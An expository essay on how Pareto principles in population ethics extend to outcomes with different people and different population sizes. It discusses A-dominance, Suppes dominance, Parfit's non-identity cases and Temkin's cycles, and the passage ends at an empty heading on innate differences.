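# Pareto principles in population ethics: comparing futures with different people and different numbers of people

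## Pareto principles and outcomes with different people

Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if it is better for at least one person and worse for no one. The principle is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and economists use it to judge taxes, markets and public projects. They formulated it for choices that don't affect who exists. Decisions with long-run effects are rarely like this, because they change who will live and how many people there will be. Population ethics, a field between moral philosophy and welfare economics, deals with how to rank outcomes that contain different people.

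An outcome here means a complete history of the world, described only by who exists and how well each life goes. Lifetime welfare is a number that represents how well a life goes as a whole, with higher numbers for better lives.

### The principles for a fixed population

Weak Pareto is the principle that if the same people exist in two outcomes and each is better off in the first, the first is better. For example, an outcome in which two people have welfare levels (5, 5) is better than one in which the same two people have (4, 4). Strong Pareto requires only that at least one of them is better off in the first outcome and none is worse off. It ranks (5, 4) above (4, 4), while weak Pareto leaves this pair unranked because the second person gains nothing. Pareto indifference is the principle that if the same people exist in both outcomes and each is equally well off in both, the outcomes are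 equally good. Suppose two histories differ only in that a canyon nobody ever sees collapses in one of them. Pareto indifference implies that the histories are equally good, so anyone who thinks the canyon matters in itself has to reject the principle.

Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, describes Pareto as an apparently incontrovertible axiom of economics for about a hundred years. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* that it is attractive because it permits judgments about what is better without comparing one person's welfare with another's. This mattered a great deal after the 1930s. According to a history on Econlib, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons are impossible, partly because each person's welfare scale has arbitrary units and partly because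 nobody can compare one person's felt happiness with another's. The Pareto criterion survived this criticism because it doesn't require those comparisons.

Suppose two people have welfare levels (10, 3) in one outcome and (8, 4) in another. The first outcome has the larger sum, 13 against 12. If we measure the second person's welfare in units a third the size, their levels become 9 and 12, and the sums become 19 and 20. The second outcome now has the larger sum, although nothing about anyone's life has changed. Changing the units cannot reverse a Pareto judgment, because such a judgment compares each person only with themselves. But strong Pareto does not rank this pair, because the first person is better off in the first outcome and the second person is better off in the second.

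The Pareto principle has had critics even for a fixed population. Sakamoto recalls Amartya Sen's 1970 result that weak Pareto, combined with a minimal guarantee of individual liberty, can produce a cyclical ranking. In that case Pareto conflicts with another value, but when the population varies, the first problem is working out what the principle means.

### Profiles and kinds of choice

A profile lists the lifetime welfare level of each possible person, with ∅ for anyone who never exists. In (5, ∅, 3), the first and third people exist and the second does not. Someone who never exists has no welfare level, which is different from existing with a welfare level of 0. One of the main disputes in population ethics is whether ∅ may nonetheless be treated as equivalent to some number.

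Anyone who ranks profiles assumes Pareto indifference, as Sakamoto points out, because two histories with the same profile count as the same item in the ranking. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome reaches the same result more cautiously. He allows that the welfare of animals and other things may matter, and assumes only that one can evaluate human welfare separately from them.

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted choices by their effect on the population. Same people choices change neither who exists nor how many people exist, same number choices change only who exists, and different number choices change both. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) illustrated these types with an example involving three women and a disease that kills at forty but does no earlier harm.

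Ruth is already pregnant with a child who has a disease, and a painless treatment would let the child live to eighty. If the child's welfare is 40 without treatment and 80 with it, and Ruth's is w either way, her options are (w, 40) and (w, 80). Strong Pareto favours treatment. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease; if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Her options are (w, 40, ∅) and (w, ∅, 80), where ∅ means that the person never exists. Most people think it better that she waits, but none of the fixed-population principles applies. Sarah can have a child with the disease or no child, so her options are (w, 40) and (w, ∅). Many people have no firm view about which of these outcomes is better.

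Parfit also distinguished pure same number cases, in which nobody exists in both outcomes, from mixed cases, in which some people do. Real choices are mixed, since at least the person choosing exists in both outcomes.

Different number choices can involve tens of millions of people. Kuruc and colleagues quote the economist Angus Deaton on the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, in which around thirty-five million people starved and perhaps forty million births did not happen. Economists know how to value the deaths, but it is an open question whether the missing births should also count as losses.

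### The non-identity effect

A policy has a non-identity effect when it changes the timing of conceptions, so that different people come to exist. Each person grew from one egg and one sperm cell. A delay of seconds would almost certainly bring a different sperm cell to the egg, and a delay of more than a month would mean a different egg too. Parfit rests his argument on the longer interval. He claims that anyone not conceived within a month of their actual conception date would in fact never have existed. He presents this as a fact about what would have happened, not a necessary truth about identity, so that people with rival theories of identity can all accept it.

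Policies such as a new tax or train line affect who is born by changing who meets whom, which couples form and when they have children. These differences spread over time. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a rival policy instead. He asks how many people could truly claim that they would have existed without railways and motor cars. *Intergenerational Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a modern example, the European Commission's 2014 estimate that the European student exchange programme Erasmus may have led to more than a million babies.

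Parfit's central case is Depletion. A community can conserve certain resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been, though still worth living. To write this as a profile, let the first entry stand for people who exist either way, the second for later people who exist only under Depletion, and the third for an equal number of later people who exist only under Conservation. With invented numbers:

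- Conservation: (50, ∅, 90)
- Depletion: (52, 50, ∅)

Nobody who ever lives under Depletion can complain that Conservation would have been better for them. The first group gains from Depletion, and the later people, at 50, have lives worth living and would never have existed under Conservation. Parfit observes that this holds whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit them, since Depletion either benefits the later people or at least does not make them worse off. Yet the different people who would have lived later under Conservation would have been at 90, and Parfit concludes that this difference must give some moral reason against Depletion.

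In his starker 2017 version, a cheap energy policy warms the climate, and centuries later floods and heat waves kill many people. These people, too, would never have existed under the expensive policy, so the cheap policy is not worse even for those it kills.

Depletion might violate the later people's rights if everyone has a right to as good a life as other generations enjoy. But nobody could have fulfilled that right for these particular people, and they may waive it if they are glad to be alive. The appeal to rights also does not cover a milder case, Lesser Depletion, in which later people are still much better off than people today. It is hard to see what right they could have to an even better life. Other philosophers argue that an act can harm or wrong people without making them worse off, or accept that choices like Depletion are not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's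 *The Nonidentity Problem* surveys these replies.

Parfit also asked whether an effect matters less when it is worse for nobody. Suppose there is money for only one of two medical programmes. The first tests women during pregnancy for a treatable condition, and so prevents a disability in 1,000 children a year. The second tests women before conception for a condition that passes within two months. Women who have it wait to conceive, so 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 different children with the disability. Cancelling the first programme is worse for particular children, but cancelling the second is worse for no one, because the children born with the disability would not otherwise have existed and their lives are well worth living. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile and called this the No-Difference View. By 2017 he acknowledged that fewer people agreed with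 it than he had expected. Many philosophers think there is some reason against choices like Depletion, but a weaker one than if the same people would exist either way and be worse off.

### Conditions on a ranking

Pareto principles compare two outcomes at a time. Four further conditions govern how the comparisons fit together.

Transitivity is the principle that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. So someone who thinks that (6, 6) is at least as good as (5, 5), and that (5, 5) is at least as good as (9, 1), must also think that (6, 6) is at least as good as (9, 1).

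Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. It requires that if each outcome in a chain is better than the next, the last is not better than the first. Someone who ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but has no view on how X compares with Z, violates transitivity but not acyclicity. They would violate acyclicity only if they also ranked Z above X. Acyclicity is close to the least one can ask of a ranking meant to guide choice. As Sakamoto notes, it is necessary and sufficient for every finite set of options to contain one that no other option is better than.

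Transitivity implies that if X and Y are equally good, and Y and Z are equally good, then X and Z are equally good. Some people doubt this. Sakamoto cites an example from R. Duncan Luce in which a drinker cannot tell black coffee from coffee with one grain of sugar, or one grain from two, and so on for thousands of cups. If the drinker's indifference were transitive, the drinker would be indifferent between black coffee and syrup. The example counts against assuming that indifference based on taste is transitive. It is less clear that it counts against the transitivity of "equally good", which does not depend on anyone's ability to tell options apart.

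Completeness requires that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Strong Pareto by itself gives an incomplete ranking because it does not rank (9, 1) against (5, 5). Many economic models assume completeness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, people often lack complete preferences in daily life and do not need them.

Anonymity is the principle that only the pattern of welfare levels matters, not which person has which level, so (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. Broome extends this to non-existence, marked ∅, which makes (9, 1, ∅) and (∅, 9, 1) equally good. This form of anonymity implies that the two medical programmes are equally good. Suppose a healthy life has a welfare level of 80 and a life with the disability has 60. The first position represents a child whom pregnancy testing could treat, and the other two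 represent the two possible children of a woman with the other condition. Pregnancy testing yields (80, 60, ∅) and testing before conception yields (60, ∅, 80), which is the same pattern. Anyone who thinks one outcome is better must reject this form of anonymity. But accepting anonymity requires comparing different people's welfare, and the great advantage of Pareto was that it didn't require such comparisons.

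### Three formulas for ranking populations

If welfare levels are comparable, we can go beyond Pareto principles and assign each outcome a value. In the three standard formulas, u₁ to uₙ are the welfare levels of the n people who exist, and anyone who doesn't, marked ∅, is left out.

- Total welfare: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Average welfare: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Critical-level sum: (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), or Σ(u − c)

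The constant c is the critical level, the lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. For a fixed population, all three formulas give the same ranking, because the average is the total divided by a constant and the critical-level sum is the total minus a constant. All three then satisfy weak and strong Pareto. They can rank outcomes differently once n changes. Let A contain two people, and let B contain the same two people, just as well off, plus a third at level 6.

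| Formula | A = (10, 8, ∅) | B = (10, 8, 6) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 18 | 24 | B |
| Average | 9 | 8 | A |
| Critical-level sum, c = 5 | 8 | 9 | B |
| Critical-level sum, c = 7 | 4 | 3 | A |

The added person lowers the average because 6 is below 9. They raise the critical-level sum if c is below 6 and lower it if c is above 6. Broome regards the total and the critical-level sum as one theory on two scales, since moving the zero of welfare to c turns the critical-level sum into the total. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle how good a life at the critical level is. If zero marks the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, then the total is the critical-level sum with c = 0. In that case, enough lives barely above neutral outweigh any population of excellent lives, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. With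 c = 7, adding the person at 6 makes the outcome worse even though their life is good for them.

### People who exist in only one outcome

None of these formulas is a Pareto principle, and someone who distrusts comparisons between people may hope to rank A and B without these formulas. Two of the three people have the same welfare in both outcomes, so the ranking would depend on whether B is better for the third person than A, in which that person never exists.

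Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proposed two extensions of Pareto efficiency that differ in how they treat potential people who are never born. As Kuruc and colleagues explain, one leaves the welfare of non-existence undefined and applies only to people who exist in both outcomes. The other gives non-existence a numerical value and includes everybody. If that value is 0, B is better than A for someone and worse for no one under theGJT extension that includes everybody. B is better for nobody when only the two people who exist in both outcomes count.

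Among people who exist under both policies, Depletion brings only gains, from 50 to 52, so a rule confined to them favours it. If everyone counts and non-existence is worth 0, Depletion is better for the people it brings into existence and worse for those it keeps out, who get 0 instead of 90, so a Pareto comparison cannot rank the policies. Broome concludes that the principle requires the same population in both outcomes. With that restriction, it ranks hardly any pair of long-run policies. Ranking more of them requires deciding whom "someone" and "no one" refer to, and whether an outcome can be better or worse for a person who never exists in it.

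## Comparing only people who exist in both outcomes

The most natural way to extend Pareto to outcomes with different populations is to leave out anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes and apply strong Pareto to everyone else. Golosov and colleagues call this A-dominance. One outcome A-dominates another if at least one person who exists in both is better off in the first and no such person is worse off. Let N(X) be the set of people in outcome X, and uᵢ(X) the welfare of person i in X. Then X A-dominates Y if uᵢ(X) ≥ uᵢ(Y) for every i in N(X) ∩ N(Y), with strict inequality for at least one of them. An outcome is A-efficient if no other feasible outcome A-dominates it.

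A-dominance requires no comparisons between different people, and no view on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. When the same people exist in both outcomes, it is strong Pareto. But it leaves out people who exist in only one outcome, however their lives go. As Pérez-Nievas (2023) points out in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, adding a person who affects nobody else leaves social welfare unchanged, whatever that person's living conditions. If the addition also benefits someone, it counts as an improvement, so (11, −50) A-dominates (10, ∅). Removing people doesn't count against an outcome either. Sakamoto notes that an outcome with one person slightly above 10 beats an outcome in which that person and any number of others are at 10.

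### Two cycles

A-dominance can also rank outcomes in a circle. Sakamoto takes the simplest example from Larry Temkin's 1987 article *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*. It has three possible people and three outcomes: U = (2, 1, ∅), V = (1, ∅, 2) and W = (∅, 2, 1).

- U against V: only person 1 exists in both, with 2 in U and 1 in V, so U is better.
- V against W: only person 3 exists in both, with 2 in V and 1 in W, so V is better.
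- W against U: only person 2 exists in both, with 2 in W and 1 in U, so W is better.

This violates acyclicity, and whichever outcome one picks, another is better according to the principle. But all three contain one person at 2 and one at 1, so anyone who accepts anonymity will call them equally good. It might then seem not to matter much which one we choose by following a confused principle.

Kuruc and colleagues give a cycle in which it does matter.

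| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | ∅ | 20 |
| Y | 9 | ∅ | 9 | 18 |
| Z | ∅ | 11 | 0 | 11 |

X A-dominates Y because person 1 has 10 instead of 9. Y A-dominates Z because person 3 has 9 instead of 0. Both judgments are sensible, and one could also reach the first by matching the members of X and Y one for one. But Z A-dominates X because person 2 has 11 instead of 10, even though Z also has someone at 0 where X has someone at 10. It is hard to believe that Z is better than X, even apart from the cycle that the three judgments form.

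If X, Y and Z are the only options, none of them is A-efficient. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"*, prove that A-efficient outcomes do exist in their economic model, apart from special cases involving ties. Their proof relies on founders, people alive at the start who therefore exist in every outcome. If one outcome uniquely maximises a weighted sum of the founders' welfare, every other outcome is worse for at least one founder, so none A-dominates it.

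This guarantees very little for anyone else. Suppose we add a founder to Kuruc and colleagues' example, with welfare 20 in X, 20 in Y and 21 in Z. Z still A-dominates X, and X still A-dominates Y, but Y no longer A-dominates Z because the founder is worse off in Y. This removes the cycle and leaves Z as the only A-efficient outcome.

### Keeping the comparison group fixed

The cycles arise because different comparisons count different people. One repair is to count only those who exist in every available outcome. This rules out cycles, but Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) describes a case that shows a problem with it. A woman plans to conceive in a few months and learns that her child will have a disability unless she has treatment now. The treatment would not change which child she has. With invented numbers, her options are (w, 80) with treatment, (w, 40) without it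 and (w, ∅) if she remains childless. The child doesn't count because she could remain childless, so the repaired principle gives no reason for treatment. This violates strong Pareto, because the same two people exist with and without treatment, and treatment makes one of them much better off and the other no worse off.

Parfit was replying to the philosopher Peter Singer, who had proposed holding the number of people fixed instead of their identities. Under what Parfit calls Singer's Core Principle, we compare the best-off P people in each outcome, where P is the size of the smaller population. They need not be the same people, so the principle can apply to policies with a non-identity effect. Parfit tested it on three possible futures, each with twice as many people as the one before and with people worse off on average. He used a diagram, but the following numbers fit his description.

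| Future | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 1 person at 20 | 1 person at 12 | 16 |
| B* | 2 people at 18 | 2 people at 10 | 14 |
| C* | 4 people at 15 | 4 people at 7 | 11 |

Between A* and B*, the core has two people. The best-off two average 18 in B* and 16 in A*, so B* is better. Between B* and C*, the core has four people, and C* is better by an average of 15 to 14. Between A* and C*, the core has two people again, and A* is better by an average of 16 to 15. The principle no longer depends on who anyone is, but it produces the same kind of cycle as A-dominance because the size of the core varies between comparisons.

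Singer's second version, which Parfit named the Hard Core Principle, sets P at the smallest population that any available policy would produce, so all comparisons made at one time use the same core. Singer assumed that a population cannot shrink. On that assumption, a generation the size of A* has a core of two and should aim for B*, which Parfit says means four children per couple. But once B* exists, the smallest possible next generation has four people, and the principle favours C*. Each generation that follows the principle makes the population larger and the average life worse, and two steps lead to C*, which the first generation judged worse than A*. The only assumption Parfit found that avoids such conflicts is that people could stop having children altogether, but then the core is empty and the principle has no implications. According to Chan's *Intransitivity and Future Generations*,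 Singer later abandoned the principle.

### Dominance from above and from below

Broome's 2018 work on efficiency starts from preferences instead of welfare levels. Someone's preferences may depend on which outcome they live in, so he asks whose preferences count, and in which outcome they hold them. He defines three versions of Pareto dominance:

- A dominates B from above if, among the people in A, someone prefers A and no one prefers B.
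- A dominates B from below if, among the people in B, someone prefers A and no one prefers B.
- A narrowly dominates B if someone who exists in both prefers A whichever of the two they live in, and no one who exists in both would prefer B in either.

If preferences follow welfare and stay the same across outcomes, narrow dominance is the same as A-dominance, which Broome shows can be cyclic. The other two versions also count people who exist in only one of the outcomes. These people may prefer that outcome because they exist in it.

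Two outcomes can each dominate the other from above, so dominance from above is not even asymmetric. Suppose the outcomes are (7, ∅) and (∅, 7), and each person would be glad to exist. Everyone in the first outcome prefers the first, and everyone in the second prefers the second, so each dominates the other from above. This can also happen with a fixed population, if someone would prefer the city when living in the city and the village when living in the village.

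Two outcomes can dominate each other from below only if people in each would prefer the other. This could happen with (−5, ∅) and (∅, −5) if each person would wish never to have existed. Broome thinks such preferences go against human nature, because people adapt to their circumstances and tend to favour the state they are in. If so, dominance from below is asymmetric in practice. He suspects that adaptation might also rule out longer cycles, but doesn't know how to show it. He thinks it would be a pity if the concept of efficiency depended on a contingent fact of psychology.

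Temkin's example suggests that avoiding the cycle also requires people to prefer existing to never existing. If they have no preference between the two, U dominates V from below, because person 1 prefers U and person 3 is indifferent. The other two comparisons work the same way, so the cycle returns. If everyone prefers existing, person 3 prefers V, so U no longer dominates it.

More generally, suppose that everyone prefers existing and that preferences don't vary between outcomes. Then A dominates B from below only if everyone in B also exists in A and none of them is worse off there. Cycles are impossible, because every outcome in a cycle would have to contain the same people, and ordinary Pareto comparisons don't form cycles. But the principle becomes very demanding, because it can favour a policy only if everyone who would have lived without the policy also lives with it.

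### Giving up transitivity

Temkin himself responded by questioning transitivity. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) contrasts two views of what makes outcomes good. On the internal aspects view, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, so one could in principle score each outcome. "Better than" is then transitive because "higher score than" is. On the essentially comparative view, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Temkin thinks many people's ideals work this way, including the most plausible version of the Pareto principle.

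Temkin calls another of these ideals the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, the aim is to make people who will exist anyway as well off as possible. People whose existence depends on the choice matter only in that they should not be worse off than they would be in another available outcome. Temkin starts from a world of ten billion people at welfare level 1,000, written (1000, ∅), to which ten billion others could be added.

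- (1100, 800) is better than the starting point, because the original people gain.
- The starting point is better than (800, 1100), because the original people lose.
- (1100, 800) and (800, 1100) are equally good if they are the only options, because both groups then exist either way and count equally.

Transitivity would require (1100, 800) to be better than (800, 1100). Temkin argued for years that "better than" is not transitive, and Sakamoto still attributes to him the view that transitivity should be abandoned. But by 2014 Temkin considered his earlier claims "too strong". He now treats transitivity as one of several appealing premises that cannot all be true, and he doesn't say which one is false.

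Temkin acknowledges that abandoning transitivity would undermine a common way of making choices. Someone choosing between seven cars can compare two at a time and discard the worse one, but only if no discarded car could be better than the final choice. Parfit objects that cyclic principles give no guidance about what to do. Sakamoto adds that they expose people to a money pump. Someone who has V in Temkin's cycle would pay a little to exchange it for U, a little more to exchange U for W, and more again to get back to V.

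Singer had briefly considered accepting intransitive judgments, on the grounds that each comparison involves different considerations. Parfit agreed that this explained the intransitivity, but he didn't think it justified accepting it. He allowed that intransitivity may be tolerable in some settings, such as majority voting, but not in a principle about which population to create.

Philosophers also dispute whether person-affecting ideas support intransitivity at all. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that they lend it very limited support even if value is essentially comparative. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, finds serious problems in Temkin's formulations and proposes a view in the same spirit that need not reject transitivity. Giving up transitivity may not solve the wider problems of population ethics either.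 *Population paradoxes without transitivity* argues that the paradoxes return as conflicts about what people ought to do, and that the field's impossibility theorems can be proved without assuming transitivity. Abandoning transitivity also does not make it more believable that (∅, 11, 0) is better than (10, 10, ∅).

### Who exists in both outcomes

Temkin concedes that the Narrow Person-Affecting View is not plausible in non-identity cases, which include most long-run policies. Depletion A-dominates Conservation, and would still do so if the later people under Depletion had lives at −50. Kuruc and colleagues conclude that A-efficiency in effect covers only people who have already been conceived or soon will be. Parfit observed in 1976 that this is more extreme than giving later generations less weight, because it gives them no weight at all.

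Economic models often avoid this result by using a different test of whether someone is the same person in both outcomes. Golosov and colleagues identify people by their parents and their place in the birth order, so a founder's second child is the same person whenever that child is born. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, compare this with identifying people by their date of birth.

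They imagine parents who want two children, Alex and Robin, and want to treat them equally. Suppose that with only Alex, who inherits everything, the parents have a welfare level of 10 and Alex has 12. With both children, the parents have 11 and each child has 8. If birth order determines identity, Alex is the firstborn either way, and the options are (10, 12, ∅) and (11, 8, 8), where ∅ marks a person who never exists. The parents are better off in the second option and Alex is worse off, so neither option A-dominates the other. But suppose that birth date determines identity, and that parents who have two children have both at different times from when they would have had only one. The options are then (10, 12, ∅, ∅) and (11, ∅, 8, 8). Only the parents exist in both, and they are better off in the second, so it A-dominates the first.

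Identifying people by birth date is much closer to the biology behind the non-identity effect. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove that, with this definition, if parents can freely time births over a long enough period, every A-efficient outcome maximises the founder's welfare. If some descendants don't use their resources as the founder would wish, she can do better by having different descendants who will, and the comparison ignores those she replaces because they don't exist in both outcomes.

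### Externalities without inefficiency

An externality is a cost or benefit that people impose on others without paying or being paid for it, such as the harm from greenhouse gas emissions. Economists usually infer that an externality makes an outcome inefficient. If the people harmed would pay more for a reduction in emissions than the emitters would accept, some deal would benefit both sides. Such deals are possible in principle across generations because lives overlap. Young people can compensate old people now and receive compensation later from people who are younger still.

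Broome argues that the inference fails when policy affects who exists. Let B be an outcome with emissions, (50, 60, ∅). According to the standard theory, there is a better outcome for the same people, say A = (50, 65, ∅). But reaching A means reallocating goods, which can change who is born, so the actual result may be A′ = (50, ∅, 65). Person 2, who would have gained in A, doesn't exist in A′ and prefers B if they are glad to be alive. So A′ does not dominate B from below. It does not A-dominate B either, because person 1 is equally well off in both. B may therefore be efficient by either standard, although emissions make the lives of later people worse than they could have been.

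Externalities among people who are already alive are different. If cutting emissions benefits some of them and harms none, the cut A-dominates doing nothing. But this would be true even if the cut somehow left every later generation in misery, so A-dominance is a poor reason to call the cut efficient.

In their supplement, Golosov and colleagues give an example in which pollution does make the market outcome A-inefficient. Parents choose how many children to have, and the children later produce goods that pollute. Each child ignores the harm their production does to others, and each parent ignores the pollution that another child will add. The A-efficient outcome requires a tax on production and a tax on children. If there are too many children, having fewer benefits the parents and the children who are still born, and the children who are never born don't count.

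The market outcome would be A-inefficient even if the taxes replaced every child with a different one, so that only the parents existed in both outcomes. The parents care about how well their children live, and the A-efficient outcome is best for the parents themselves. Broome's solution is to define efficiency by the resources left to future people instead of their preferences.

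## Matching different people one for one

A-dominance compares each person's welfare in one outcome with the same person's welfare in the other, so it leaves out anyone who exists in only one of them. Another approach is to compare positions, regardless of who occupies them. If Clare conceives now, her child will have a welfare level of 40, and if she waits, a different child will have 80. We can pair these two possible children and say that the later one would be better off than the earlier one, without claiming that either of them gains or loses anything.

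One outcome Suppes-dominates another if we can pair the people in the two outcomes one for one so that everyone in the first is at least as well off as their partner in the second, and someone is better off. To check this, we rank the people in each outcome from best off to worst off and pair those with the same rank. If this pairing fails, every other pairing fails too.

In the Depletion case, the first group has 50 and the later people have 90 under Conservation. Under Depletion, the first group has 52 and the later people have 50. If the later group is at least as large as the first, Conservation Suppes-dominates Depletion, because we can match everyone at 52 under Depletion with someone at 90 under Conservation, and everyone at 50 under Conservation with someone at 50 under Depletion. But this result depends on the exact numbers. If the later people had 51 under Depletion, nobody there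 would be at 50 or below to match with the people at 50 under Conservation, so neither policy would dominate.

The name comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who defined a relation called "more just than" for two people in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966). One person ranks everything that could happen to either of them. An outcome is more just than another if it is at least as good in both positions and better in one, either as things stand or after the two people trade places. Suppes applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. It is more just for both to get a light sentence than for both to get a heavier one. But the relation can't rank either outcome against one where one suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence.

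### Deriving the principle

Suppes dominance follows from strong Pareto, anonymity and transitivity. In Clare's case the steps are:

- (w, ∅, 80) and (w, 80, ∅) are equally good, by anonymity.
- (w, 80, ∅) is better than (w, 40, ∅), by strong Pareto.
- So (w, ∅, 80) is better than (w, 40, ∅), by transitivity.

Clare may be unable to bring about the middle outcome, where the first child lives to eighty, but it is only a step in the argument. The same steps work for any pairing. We give each person in the worse outcome their partner's welfare, apply strong Pareto, and use anonymity to move the welfare levels back to the partners.

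Anonymity is a lot to assume at the start. Francis, in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, derives it from judgments like the one about Clare. Francis begins with the principle that adding a better life is better than adding a different person's worse life, whoever else exists and however well off they are. This suggests that adding either of two equally good lives is equally good, since the slightest improvement to one of them would tip the balance. Anonymity then follows by replacing people one at a time. To get from (9, 1) to (1, 9), we need two extra possible people:

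(9, 1, ∅, ∅) → (∅, 1, 9, ∅) → (∅, ∅, 9, 1) → (∅, 9, ∅, 1) → (1, 9, ∅, ∅)

Each step replaces one person with another who is equally well off, so each outcome is as good as the one before, and by transitivity the first is as good as the last. Surprisingly, a view about which child to conceive thus settles how to compare two outcomes containing the same two people. A similar chain, in which each new person is at least as well off as the one they replace, yields Suppes dominance, which Francis calls Anonymous Pareto.

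### The cycles again

Suppes dominance cannot produce a cycle among finite populations, because the dominating outcome always has a higher total. Temkin's three outcomes come out equally good, as anonymity implies. In Kuruc and colleagues' cycle, (10, 10) dominates (9, 9). Dominance cannot rank the third outcome, (11, 0), against either, because its better-off person is above everyone in the other two and its worse-off person is below them. Suppes dominance therefore avoids the strange conclusion that (11, 0) is better than (10, 10), but it doesn't give us the opposite conclusion, which most people would want. For that we need some way of weighing one person's extra unit against another's loss of ten.

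Suppes dominance can also reverse A-dominance outright. Parfit gives an example in which the numbers are years of life.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | ∅ | ∅ |
| E | ∅ | 60 | 25 | ∅ |
| F | ∅ | ∅ | 30 | 10 |

E A-dominates D because Kate lives ten years longer, and F A-dominates E because Ruth lives five years longer. If we match people by rank instead, D dominates E and E dominates F. Parfit thinks the second ordering is clearly right. Mary's seventy years don't affect A-dominance because Mary doesn't exist in E.

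### Does it matter who benefits?

The best-known argument for ignoring identity is Parfit's example of two medical programmes. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he makes identity the only relevant difference between them. A disability affects 2,000 children a year, and either programme would halve that number. The programmes would benefit different couples, but the same number of them. Neither programme could start for a year, so none of the children has been conceived and the moral status of a fetus is not at issue.

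Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and would have preferred testing before conception if it worked in even a few more cases. He relied on the general claim that if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived, even if they are different people. When the same people exist either way, this agrees with the ordinary principle that it is bad to affect people for the worse. Parfit thought the ordinary principle is well regarded because most moral thinking is about such cases.

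But this is mostly an appeal to intuition, and Parfit admitted he had no adequate reply to people who don't share it. Francis tries to provide such a reply.

| Outcome | Adam | Steve | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | ∅ |
| B | 60 | ∅ | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | ∅ |

Suppose someone denies that A is better than B, on the grounds that B is worse for nobody. A and C contain the same two people with their welfare levels swapped, so they are presumably equally good. Then C isn't better than B either. But going from C to B lowers Adam's welfare by 20 and replaces Steve with someone worse off. It is hard to deny that this makes things worse.

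I find no easy way around this for someone who accepts anonymity among a fixed set of people.

Some people doubt this kind of anonymity. Francis cites another case of Parfit's, with a hundred people. In one outcome, the first person is at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 100. In the other, the first person is at 100 and everyone else is one unit lower. The pattern is the same, but one might prefer the second outcome because the first makes one person 99 units worse off to make everyone else one unit better off. Francis replies that the argument only needs swaps between two people at a time. That is true, but a series of such swaps leads from one outcome to the other, so anyone who thinks each swap leaves things equally good, and who accepts transitivity, must still call the two outcomes equally good.

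### Complaints without complainants

The main objection to ignoring identity is that any complaint about a choice must belong to someone who exists. If Clare conceives now, her child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. The healthier child she could have had by waiting has no complaint either, because that child never exists. Parfit sees some force in this objection, since it seems that we can't owe anything to people who never exist.

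Parfit replies by comparing Clare with Sarah, whose only alternative is to have no child. Both women have a child who will live to forty, and they treat their children the same way. Most people think Sarah does nothing wrong. So if Clare does, the reason must involve the child she could have had instead, not how she treats her actual child. Parfit adds that morality involves more than avoiding complaints, because people can also have reasons to be grateful for what others did.

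The objection is also about which acts are wrong, whereas Suppes dominance is about which outcomes are better, so one can accept both. The philosopher David Boonin, for example, denies that conceiving the worse-off child is wrong but, as Francis points out, agrees that conceiving the other child would have much better consequences.

A compromise, which Parfit calls the Two-Tier View, gives more weight to benefits to people who exist either way than to benefits that come from replacing one person with another. This brings back Temkin's cycle. Person 1 is one unit better off in U = (2, 1, ∅) than in V = (1, ∅, 2), but U has person 2 at 1 where V has person 3 at 2. If the gain to person 1 counts for more, U is better than V. By the same reasoning, V is better than W, and W is better than U. Temkin suggests that the three outcomes might be equally good when all are available, even though U would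 be better than V if they were the only options. Parfit answers that how good an outcome is can't depend on what else we could bring about, although what we ought to do might.

Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, argues that benefits to particular people count for more only when the person choosing has a special duty to them, as parents may. The extra weight comes from that duty, not from the value of the outcome. Suppose a medicine causes birth defects. A health service could detect pregnancies early and switch the women to another drug, or it could have women use contraception until they stop taking the medicine, so that they conceive different children later. The second programme would prevent twice as many cases. On the Two-Tier View, the choice depends on whether benefits to particular people count more than twice as much as other benefits, and Wilkinson finds that none of the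 view's defenders has said how much more they count. Wilkinson concludes that policymakers should choose the more effective programme, because they usually have no special duty to people not yet conceived.

### Innate differences

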